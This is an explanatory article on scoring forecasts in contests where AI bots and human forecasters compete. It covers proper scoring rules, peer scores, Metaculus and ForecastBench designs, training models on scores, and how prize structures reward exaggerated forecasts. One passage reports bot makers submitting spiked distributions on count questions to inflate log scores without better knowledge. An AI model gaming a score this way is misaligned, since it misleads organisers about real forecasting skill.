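# AI and Human Forecasters in Scored Competitions: Truthful Reporting, Incentives and Aggregation

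## How forecasts are scored and how models enter contests

Entrants in a forecasting contest give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Two typical questions, from a 2026 contest for AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus, were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before March 15 (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*). Until recently, nearly all entrants were people. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now enter too, sometimes in separate contests and sometimes on the same leaderboard as people.

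Organisers want to learn who forecasts well and to get probabilities that others can act on. Both aims are harder to meet if entrants report something other than what they believe, so the design of the score matters.

### Scoring a single probability

A probability forecast for a yes-no question is a number between 0 and 1. One outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good, since an event with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Contests therefore score many forecasts and add up or average the scores.

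The two most common scoring formulas are the Brier score and the logarithmic score, or log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o, (f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, up to a maximum of 0, and a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 0 scores minus infinity.

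Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening and is choosing between reporting 70% and 90%. The last column shows the average of the two possible scores, weighted by her belief.

| Rule and report | Score if Yes | Score if No | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Brier, 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Log, 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| Log, 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |

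Under both rules, a forecaster who believes 70% but reports 90% gets a better score if the event happens. The score is still worse on average, because the extra penalty in the three cases out of ten when the event doesn't happen is larger than the gain in the other seven. Whatever the forecaster believes, reporting anything else gives a worse expected score. With belief p, the expected Brier score of a report f is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals p.

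In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) call a scoring rule R, which gives a score of R(y, x) for report y and outcome x, strictly proper if a forecaster with belief p expects a strictly higher score from reporting p than from any other report. They trace such rules to work by Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952, when meteorologists wanted a way to both encourage truthful forecasts and compare forecasters.

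Many natural-looking scoring rules give forecasters a better expected score for misreporting their beliefs. If the score were the probability placed on the actual outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect 0.58 from reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), 0.66 from reporting 90% and 0.70 from reporting 100%.

The two proper rules differ most at the extremes. The Brier score is never worse than 1, while the log score has no lower limit. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%, which raises her log score by 0.009 if she is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong. Metaculus restricts forecasts on yes-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9% so that one very bad score doesn't outweigh the rest of a season.

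On numeric questions, entrants submit a probability distribution, and the log score uses the height of its curve at the true value. When the answer had to be a count, some bot makers submitted curves with a spike at every whole number, which raised their scores without any better knowledge of the answer. When Metaculus spots such a question, it converts it to a format with discrete outcomes.

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events to which she assigns 70% happen, and likewise for every other probability she assigns. A forecaster can be calibrated without being accurate. In the spring 2026 contest, 33% of the yes-no questions ended in Yes, so an entrant who answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated. Her average Brier score would have been about 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% every time, because giving every question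 the same probability doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Proper scores reward both calibration and the ability to make that distinction.

### Scores that compare forecasters

An average Brier score of 0.10 might be excellent on close elections and poor on questions that everyone expects to end in No. The peer score deals with this by measuring each forecaster against the others on the same question. Metaculus defines it as

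peer score = 100 × (ln p − the average of ln pᵢ over all other forecasters),

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and pᵢ is the probability that forecaster i gave to it. Take three forecasters who report 60%, 80% and 90% on one question.

| Forecaster | Report | Log score if Yes | Peer score if Yes | Peer score if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | −0.511 | −34.7 | +104.0 |
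| Ben | 80% | −0.223 | +8.5 | 0.0 |
| Chloe | 90% | −0.105 | +26.2 | −104.0 |

If the answer is Yes, Ben's log score is −0.223 and the other two average −0.308. His peer score is the difference, 0.085, multiplied by 100, which is 8.5. Each column of peer scores sums to zero, because one forecaster's gain over another is the other's loss. The peer score also remains proper. The amount subtracted from Ben's log score depends on the outcome and other people's reports, neither of which he can change, so the report that maximises his expected log score also maximises his expected peer score.

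Metaculus's Community Prediction, a running median of everyone's forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones, averages a peer score of 14.8 on the main site. A bot with the same average in a bot contest has not shown the same skill, because it is scored against different forecasters.

A head-to-head score is a peer score with only two entrants. A bot team's score against a human team is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / human team's probability), using the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. When the bots give Yes a probability of 80% and the humans give it 90%, the bots score −11.8 if the answer is Yes and +69.3 if it is No, because the probabilities for No are 20% and 10%.

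Scores also depend on timing. By default, Metaculus averages a score over the life of a question. A forecast that stands for an hour therefore gets one twenty-fourth the weight of one that stands for a day, and entrants score zero for the time before their first forecast. This favours entrants who start early and keep updating. A spot score uses only the forecast standing at one chosen moment.

### Paying for a score and ranking by it

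Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting her true belief, but whether she cares about her expected score depends on how the contest rewards it. If the organiser pays a dollar per point, the truthful report also earns the most money on average. If the organiser rewards only first place, an entrant gains nothing from fifty more points that leave her in fourth. Witkowski and colleagues observe that payment by proper score is rare outside experimental laboratories and that most real forecasting settings are competitions. One of their examples is the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster". They show that in a competition, a report more extreme than one's belief can improve the chance of winning.

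Metaculus tournaments fall between the two. An entrant's rank depends on the sum of her peer scores. Her share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of that sum, so someone with 4,000 points receives four times as much as someone with 2,000. Entrants with negative totals receive nothing. Metaculus regards the scheme as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

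### From a model to a bot

A bare model is the trained system alone. It answers a question with a probability based on what it learned in training, which stops at some date. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested models both alone and with extra help, such as recent news articles or written instructions for reasoning through the question. A bot is a program that gives a model such help automatically and enters the contest. The operator is the person or company that builds the bot, chooses the models inside it and collects any prize. Operators on Metaculus include start-ups, non-profit groups, independent researchers and students.

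Metaculus itself runs the simplest bots in wide use, 65 of them in spring 2026. They use the same prompt and mostly the same search service but run different models, so their scores can be used to compare models. Each bot first downloads the question, its background and the exact criteria for Yes and No through the platform's API, then collects news. In the search system that Karger and colleagues used, a model writes the queries, discards irrelevant articles and summarises the rest.

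The question and the news summary go into a prompt of about thirty lines, which also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model must write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the answer could turn out No and one way it could turn out Yes. Its last line must be a probability.

Language models produce text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different forecasts. The Metaculus bots run the prompt five times and combine the answers. If the runs give 55%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 85%, a bot that takes the median forecasts 64%, and the outlying 85% has little effect.

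Many operators then correct the result. If events the bot put at around 64% happened only 58% of the time on past questions, the bot can submit 58% instead. It can also cap its reports at, say, 2% and 98%, which limits the worst possible log score to −3.9, whereas a report of 0.1% would risk −6.9. Most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate and cap, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026). The bot then submits its number with a comment explaining its reasoning. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) allows no human in the loop.

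More elaborate bots follow the same outline with more parts. GreeneiBot2 is a good example, though it is a hobbyist-scale entry compared with the company systems.

Cassi AI's system breaks a question into sub-questions, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before settling on a number, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The company says the system also runs several research services in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will determine the answer.

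### Where models and people meet

Metaculus's FutureEval keeps bots and human forecasters apart and compares them afterwards. Metaculus launched the series in July 2024 as a set of bot-only contests with yes-no questions that stayed open for 24 hours. It now runs three seasons a year, each with a $50,000 prize pool and 300 to 500 questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) counts 274 bots in the summer season. In the spring season, a new question opened every two hours and closed after an hour and a half, and Metaculus scored only the forecast in place when the question closed.

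The human benchmark is a team of ten "Pros", forecasters whom Metaculus picks for their record on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In spring they answered 99 of the 297 scored questions in a private tournament that the bots could not see. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that window, so they had less time but slightly more recent news.

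Metaculus then builds a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, because choosing them on the shared questions would favour bots that were lucky on those questions. On yes-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the head-to-head score compares the two medians.

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots answer the same questions and appear on one leaderboard. The fall 2026 edition runs from August 28 to January 1, with a $5,000 prize pool and new topical questions each week (Metaculus, 2026). Bots can enter but cannot win money, and human entrants may use AI tools, so forecasts listed under human names may not be unaided. A season has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck can considerably affect the results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville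 (2026), who works with one of the competing AI companies, likens such results to exhibition matches.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares new models with human forecasts collected earlier. Each round now has 500 questions. Half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated statistics using a template, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Forecasters give one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, each for a different date. In the original design, these dates ranged from a week to ten years ahead. On market questions, forecasters also see the market's or platform's probability from ten days before the deadline.

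The stored baseline dates from July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public and gave each person 20 questions from a set of 200. The superforecasters had nine days, and about halfway through they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer further questions. The benchmark uses each group's median forecast, calculated for the superforecasters from an average of eight forecasts per question.

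A model that enters in 2026 answers different questions from the ones those people answered, so the raw Brier scores are not comparable. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains that, for market questions on the main leaderboard, the benchmark subtracts the market price's Brier score on the same question from the forecaster's. A forecaster who matched the price on the due date would get zero. The benchmark then adds back a constant for average difficulty and converts the result, B, into a "Brier Index", 100 × (1 − √B). A perfect score on this index is 100, and a raw Brier score of 0.25 corresponds to 50.

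The adjustment is fair only if beating the market is about equally hard on easy and difficult questions. Dominus found that the average forecaster does better relative to the market where the market is least certain, so this condition does not hold, but correcting for it hardly changed the superforecasters' score. The institute warns that its comparison is an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. In July 2026, it announced a new round of superforecaster forecasts for the fall.

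## What truthful reporting means when the forecaster is a model

The case for proper scoring rests on three premises about the forecaster: she has a belief (a probability that exists apart from whatever she reports), she chooses what to report, and her only aim in choosing is a better expected score. If all three hold, reporting her belief is her single best choice under a strictly proper rule. The mathematics of scoring rules proves only that this follows from the premises, so the premises themselves need checking for each kind of forecaster.

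### People

A person who says 90% while privately thinking 70% usually knows that she is doing it. Her private probability may be vague, but she has a belief that her report can differ from, and she decides what to report. It is less safe to assume that she cares only about her expected score. One reason is that a prize for first place can make exaggerating worthwhile. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, found that impatience is another reason, even when there are no rivals.

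In their example, Alice and Bob play a best-of-three series and Alice has won the first match. A forecaster gives a probability that Alice will win the series, and her payment, based on the Brier score, arrives as soon as the result is known. If Alice wins the second match, that is immediately. Otherwise it is after the third. Suppose the forecaster values the earlier payment 1 + r times as much as the later one. Her best report is then

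G = (p + er) / (1 + er),

where p is her belief that Alice will win the series and e is the chance that Alice wins it early. If the players are evenly matched, p is 75% and e is 50%. With r at 10%, the best report is 76.2%, and with r at 50% it is 80%. Alice can win early but can't lose early, so impatience gives extra weight to the outcome Yes, and extra weight on one outcome is enough to spoil any strictly proper rule. If the question were whether Bob will win, the best report would be too low.

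Metaculus awards points as soon as a question resolves, so the same incentive exists there. Hoga and Lehmann compared how 202 of its forecasters each answered two groups of questions, which they reweighted to balance the topics. Questions in one group resolved on fixed dates, such as which party would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Questions in the other could resolve Yes at any time but No only at the deadline. For events that happened 70% of the time, the average forecast was about 70% if the date was fixed and 79% if the event could happen early. These figures come from a straight line fitted to the data, which implies forecasts above 100% at the top of the range.

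The forecasters may also have sincerely overrated the chance of sudden events. Hoga and Lehmann think a cognitive bias is an unlikely explanation because forecasts were too low on a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, which rules out a general lean towards Yes. But someone who overrates sudden events would also give low forecasts on those questions, so the data can't fully separate dishonesty from error.

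### Models that train on the score and models that only receive a prompt

Some developers use a proper score as a training reward. The model writes several answers to a question whose outcome is already known, and the training algorithm makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Because the score applies directly to the report, this procedure doesn't require the model to have a belief that differs from its report, or to decide whether to disclose that belief.

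Impatience also has no obvious role here. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained on events that had already resolved, so the reward came no sooner for an early Yes than for a late No. But it does matter whether the reward includes anything besides the score. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Turtel and colleagues left it out because it would trade forecast quality against similarity to that model.

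When a general model only receives a prompt, however, the contest's score goes to the operator weeks later and doesn't change the model. The fact that the scoring rule is proper therefore does almost nothing to explain why the model answered 64%. That answer depends on what the model's earlier training rewarded, which may have been accurate prediction, answers that people liked, or both. Stating in the prompt that a Brier score will apply may change the answer, but only through what the model has learned about such instructions.

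### Which number is the belief

The bot described earlier produced forecasts ranging from 55% to 85% over five runs, with a median of 64%, and submitted 58% after recalibration. Several of these numbers could be taken as the model's "real" belief.

A single sampled answer is the weakest candidate, because running the model again may give a different one. Turtel and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored worse with one answer per question (a Brier score of 0.187) than with the median of five (0.179), before any forecasting training. Averaging many samples gives a more stable number that better describes how the model responds to a given prompt, but that number can still change with the prompt's wording.

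A language model's internal probabilities can be less consistent than the ones it states in words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so one can read off the probability of "Yes" without asking for a percentage. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares this internal number with the percentage that Qwen3.8-27B states in words. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 100%, but the average violation was 0.293 for the internal numbers and 0.122 for the stated ones.

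Researchers can also train a small classifier on a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies one such method, and at most 0.206% of the pairs it tested satisfied four coherence conditions exactly. The test allows almost no rounding error, so near misses count as failures. Still, the result gives no reason to prefer the classifier's number over the model's stated probability when the two disagree.

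The bot's final 58% may be the best of these forecasts, even though no run of the model produced it. It takes into account the model's own record, which the model didn't have. A cap is a cruder correction. If the evidence supports 0.5% and a cap forces the bot up to 2%, the bot loses about 0.8 points of expected peer score on that question. The cap is worth having if the model's very low forecasts are often wrong.

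The remaining candidate is the probability that best fits the evidence the model has, whether or not the model or the bot ever computes it.

### Do the answers fit together?

Probabilities that contradict one another can't all be the beliefs of a single coherent forecaster. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used this to test models without needing to know how events turned out. They asked models for the probabilities of logically related events and checked the answers against ten rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, and the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B if A happens must equal the probability of both.

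They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A model that gives 50% to a question and 60% to its negation allows a profit of about 0.01 on their scale, and they counted any profit that large or larger as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 58% of the negation pairs built from questions on forecasting platforms.

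Models that passed more checks also tended to forecast better, though the strength of the correlation depended heavily on the check. Violations of the rule about A and B had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on platform questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For violations of the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks by always answering 50%. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to obey particular rules, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

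The strongest models of late 2026 are much more consistent, at least on artificial problems. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine, and asked for the probability of some event. In separate chats, he asked how likely each hidden cause was and how likely the event would be under each cause. If a model is consistent, multiplying these two probabilities for each cause and adding the results should give its direct answer. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the calculated and direct answers differed by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively.

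Potash also reworded some questions to find out whether the contradictions were random. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average discrepancy, about 6 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. GLM's discrepancies mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the discrepancy. Gemini's discrepancies largely persisted. If one takes the average over many samples as a model's belief, Gemini has beliefs that contradict each other, and more sampling won't fix that. In all seven models, larger contradictions went with larger errors.

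In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built a similar test from ForecastBench questions. They asked models about related events first in separate chats and then in one. Consistency is easier within a single chat because the model can see its earlier answers, so only consistency across separate chats suggests that the answers come from one set of probabilities. Across their wider set of tests, which included updating on new evidence, models generally broke the rules of probability when they answered without reasoning, and did far better when they could reason and run code.

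Training on outcomes may also make a model more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a finding by Chandak and colleagues that rewarding a model for good forecasts reduced its violations of Paleka's rules, although the reward didn't include consistency.

### A definition that does not need beliefs

A sceptic can object that a language model has no beliefs to report, truthfully or otherwise. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that scientists who ascribe a degree of confidence to a model mean it literally, and that models plausibly have such states, though the evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if models do have them, the usual measurements may not track these states, in which case most published statements about a model's confidence would be false.

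One can avoid the dispute by defining a model's report as truthful if it equals the probability that would earn the best expected score, given the evidence the model has. This definition refers to evidence, outcomes and a report, but not to mental states. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasting systems in much the same terms. The system starts with a question and the available information, takes actions such as searching, and turns what it has gathered into a probability in a final "readout" step.

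Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, distinguish three probabilities for a model that searches for its own evidence: the best forecast given everything published by the forecast date, the best forecast given only what the model found, and the number the model reports. The expected loss from imperfect forecasting is the sum of an information gap, between the first and second, and a reporting gap, between the second and third.

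Suppose the articles a bot finds support a forecast of 60%, but it reports 70%. It also missed an article that would have moved the best forecast to 80% or 40%, with equal chance. Under the Brier score, the information gap from missing that article is the average of (0.80 − 0.60)² and (0.40 − 0.60)², or 0.04. The reporting gap from saying 70% instead of 60% is (0.70 − 0.60)², or 0.01. A forecaster who had read everything would expect a Brier score of 0.20, while the bot's expected score is 0.25. The two gaps add up to this 0.05 difference. If the bot had reported 60%, it would have been truthful but still badly informed.

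Ye and colleagues then tried to find out which gap their training had narrowed. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search news archives and forecast at several dates before each event resolved. They saved the articles the model collected before training and those it collected after, then gave each set to both versions of the model, without search tools. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all answer options, so it runs from 0 to 2.

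| Version that makes the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

The trained version scored about 0.06 better with the same articles. Switching to the better articles improved either version by only about 0.015, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities. More than half of the trained version's advantage remained when the model saw no articles, which suggests that the training also improved its default guesses.

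Defined this way, truthfulness doesn't separate lying from honest error, as it does for people. A bot that misreads an article can have the same reporting gap as one that reads it correctly but reports a different probability from the one it reached. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants a usable probability, but it matters for choosing a remedy, since better incentives won't fix a reading mistake. There is also no way to observe the best probability that Ye and colleagues define for each question. Only the outcome is seen, so in practice one can only check a model over many forecasts.

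### One model trained on five proper scores

All strictly proper rules have the same best report. To test whether it still matters which one a developer trains on, Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B separately on five of them: the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two beta scores. The spherical score divides the probability p given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Beta scores can concentrate their penalties on a chosen range of probabilities. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%.

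The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, and were about outcomes 7 to 90 days ahead. One was whether André Ventura would win the runoff in Portugal's presidential election. Turtel and colleagues used 7,076 questions for training and kept 965 for the test, and the model saw summaries of articles published before each forecast date. In every training run the model wrote eight answers per question, and the runs differed only in the reward. Each trained version answered every test question five times.

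The table gives the results. Calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and how often the events happened, after sorting the forecasts into ten bins.

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Gain from less bias | Gain from more information | Gain from less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
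| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | 0.110 | | | |

All five rewards improved the model by a statistically significant amount. A forecaster who answered 28.5% to every test question, the share that ended in Yes, would have had a Brier score of 0.204. Training on the Brier score more than doubled the model's margin over this baseline.

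The last three columns split the improvement by source, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. Bias means that forecasts are too high or too low on average. Information is variation in the forecasts that follows the outcome, so a forecaster with more of it gives higher probabilities to the events that occur. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, such as giving 55% on one run and 70% on the next after reading the same articles. The figures are estimates from a statistical model of the forecasts, so they don't add up exactly to the measured improvement.

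All versions of the model read the same articles, so in Ye and colleagues' terms the whole improvement is a smaller reporting gap. Training on the log score narrowed the gap by making the model steadier, while training on the Brier score narrowed it by helping the model get more out of the articles. This difference affects how one should use the model, because averaging several answers reduces noise but not bias. A noisy, well-informed model therefore gains more from repeated sampling than a steady one. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained version from 0.1655 to 0.1610 and the log-trained version from 0.1665 to 0.1627.

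Scoring rules with the same best report can produce different forecasters because they penalize mistakes differently, and a limited amount of training corrects the most heavily penalized mistakes first. Beta(8,8) gives errors in forecasts near 5% roughly 100,000 times less weight than errors in forecasts near 50%. Most of the events in the data did not happen, so many good forecasts are low, and this reward does little to teach the model which low number to give. That is probably why its calibration error stayed close to the untrained model's.

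The small differences between the best rules are less certain. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each, the ranking reversed. The log-trained versions averaged a Brier score of 0.1651 and the Brier-trained ones 0.1662. The log-trained versions still had lower calibration error (0.043 against 0.066) and still did better on noise, while the Brier-trained ones still did better on information. The study tested one model on one set of questions, and it ran the other three rewards only once each.

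### How training can undo a proper score

A proper score can stop rewarding truthful forecasts if the training method changes the scores before the model learns from them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, takes the reward for each answer, subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to the same question, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel et al. and Ye et al. removed the division but kept the subtraction.

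Subtracting the average is harmless for the same reason that a peer score is proper. With K answers in a group, a little algebra gives

reward − group average = (1 − 1/K) × (reward − average reward of the other answers).

The answer being scored can't affect the other answers' average, so the best report is the same as before. Ye and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the training step. On average, the step points in the same direction as it would without the subtraction, but is 1 − 1/K times as long, where K is the number of answers. With eight answers, it is seven-eighths as long.

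Dividing by the spread is different, because the spread depends on the outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of a large group of answers are 70% and half are 90%. The reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better.

| Adjusted reward | If Yes | If No | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average subtracted, answer of 70% | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| Average subtracted, answer of 90% | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
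| Also divided by spread, answer of 70% | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| Also divided by spread, answer of 90% | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

After subtraction alone, the truthful answer of 70% does better on average. An answer of 90% scores a little higher than 70% when the event happens and much lower when it doesn't, and the larger loss outweighs the greater chance that the event happens. The division makes the two differences equal in size, so only the chances matter, and 90% does better because the event is more likely to happen than not.

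Ye and colleagues derive the general rule for large groups. Dividing by the spread trains the model as if each outcome's probability had been divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 100%. In the example, 0.7/0.04 is 17.5 and 0.3/0.16 is about 1.9, so the model trains as if the event had a 90% chance. The distortion disappears only when the spreads are equal, and other spreads can flatten forecasts instead of sharpening them.

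In practice, the division has made models overconfident. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a toy model on simulated events with known probabilities. With the division, the model learned to answer 1% for every event less likely than not and 99% for every other event. Its calibration error was 0.239, against 0.002 without the division. They found the same pattern when they trained a language model to predict the results of gene experiments, with an error of 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The overconfidence reinforces itself because, as answers move above 50%, the rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence further.

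The damage is easy to miss because it barely affects how often the model leans toward the right outcome. That share hardly changed in either of Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern with GLM-4.5-Air on real events, where the division worsened the Brier and log scores but not the model's success at picking the likeliest outcome. They also point out a smaller problem with putting a floor under the log score, which some developers do so that one very bad forecast can't dominate training. If the floor is the score for a 0.1% forecast, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance does slightly better on average by reporting 0%.

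A developer could go further and reward an answer simply for beating the others in its group. Neither team trained a model this way, but one can work out what it would teach. Let p be the chance of Yes and F the share of the other answers that are lower than a given answer. If the event happens, the answer beats those below it, and if not, it beats those above it. Leaving ties aside, the share it expects to beat is

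pF + (1 − p)(1 − F) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)F.

Whenever p is above 50%, this grows with F, so the highest answer does best. Training would push the model towards 100% whether the event had a 51% or a 95% chance.

Rewarding only the best answer in each group tends to push answers to the extremes. The highest answer wins if the event happens and the lowest wins if it doesn't, so answers in the middle almost never win. If tied answers share the reward and the event has a 70% chance, a large group would tend to settle with about 70% of answers at the highest allowed probability and 30% at the lowest. The average would then be close to 70%, although no single answer would be a sensible forecast.

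## Why competing for a prize can reward untruthful forecasts

Rewarding a model for beating other answers pushes its forecasts towards 0% or 100%. A prize for first place gives contest entrants a similar reason to misreport. This applies to any entrant who wants to win, whether they make the forecasts themselves or set up a bot to do it.

### Two forecasters and one question

Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, here called Maya and Tom, who compete on a single question. Maya believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and Tom believes it has a 90% chance. If both report truthfully, Tom gets the better score if the event happens and Maya does if it doesn't, so Maya has a 20% chance of winning by her own estimate. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she estimates her chance at 80%, because she now wins if the event happens.

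If a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely, reporting 95% worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.18. It can still improve her chance of winning, because the prize depends only on who comes first. Switching to another strictly proper rule wouldn't help, because under all of them a report of 95% scores better than one of 80% if the event happens.

Tom can reason in the same way. If he expects Maya to go above 90%, he gains by going above her, and so on until both report 100%. If a coin toss settles ties, each then has a 50% chance of winning. By their own estimates, reporting less than the other would cut Maya's chance to 20% and Tom's to 10%. The organiser learns only that both thought the event was more likely than not.

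Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can't always make the truthful report strictly the best one if reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Suppose there is one yes-no question and the rivals' reports are fixed. Any report leads to one of four results: the entrant wins either way, never wins, wins only if the answer is yes, or wins only if it is no. Since there are infinitely many possible beliefs and only four results, some entrants can misreport without reducing their chance of winning. Contests that choose the winner partly by lottery can avoid this problem.

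### A bonus for being best

Many forecasters care about both their score and their rank. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models a forecaster whose utility combines a proper score with a bonus for beating a rival, and shows that she should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than she believes.

A simplified version gives a sense of how much. Let her utility be

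(1 − w) × score + w × chance of winning,

where the score is the Brier score with its sign reversed and w is the weight she puts on winning. Suppose the rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, whatever the outcome. Her best report is then

r = p + w(2p − 1) / (2(1 − w)),

where p is her belief, as long as the result is between 0 and 1. If she believes 70%, she should report 75% when w is 0.2, 90% when it is 0.5, and 100% when it is 0.6 or more. A belief of 50% stays where it is, and lower beliefs move towards 0%.

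An informed rival can make the incentive stronger. He tends to report high probabilities for events that happen, so when the answer is Yes, she has to report an even higher one to beat him. When the answer is No, he has probably reported a low probability and would have beaten her anyway. If he is calibrated, has independent information and started from a 50% chance, her best report at w = 0.2 rises from 75% to 83%.

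Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that exaggeration can make calibrated forecasters look overconfident, and that someone who knows about the incentive can correct for the exaggeration. In the simplified version with w = 0.5, a report of 90% always means a belief of 70%. But everyone who believes 75% or more reports 100%, so no one can tell from that report whether the forecaster believed 76% or 99%.

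### Why the most accurate entrant may not win

Even if nobody misreports, the best forecaster may have little chance of coming first. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated a contest with 300 entrants and 100 yes-no questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The best entrant reported every true probability exactly. Each of the others had a fixed error size of up to 30 percentage points and was too high or too low at random. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the most accurate entrants never won.

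This is surprising because the more accurate forecaster usually wins a one-on-one comparison. In the same simulated contest, a perfect forecaster beat one with 10-point errors 87% of the time.

Suppose 100 events each have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster answers 50% every time and always gets a total Brier score of exactly 25. A forecaster who answers 40% or 60% at random has a worse expected total, 26, but his total has a standard deviation of 1, so he beats her about 15% of the time. If she faces twenty such rivals, at least one of them beats her about 95% of the time.

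The table extends the example to larger errors. Lower totals are better, and the last column shows the total of an entrant whose luck is three standard deviations better than average.

| Size of errors | Expected total | Standard deviation | Total with very good luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 10 points | 26 | 1 | 23 |
| 15 points | 27.25 | 1.5 | 22.75 |
| 20 points | 29 | 2 | 23 |
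| 30 points | 34 | 3 | 25 |

In a field of 300, a few entrants will have luck close to this. Forecasters with moderate errors benefit most, because their scores vary a lot and their expected totals aren't much worse than the best forecaster's. A perfect forecaster could match their chance of winning the prize by adding random errors to her own reports.

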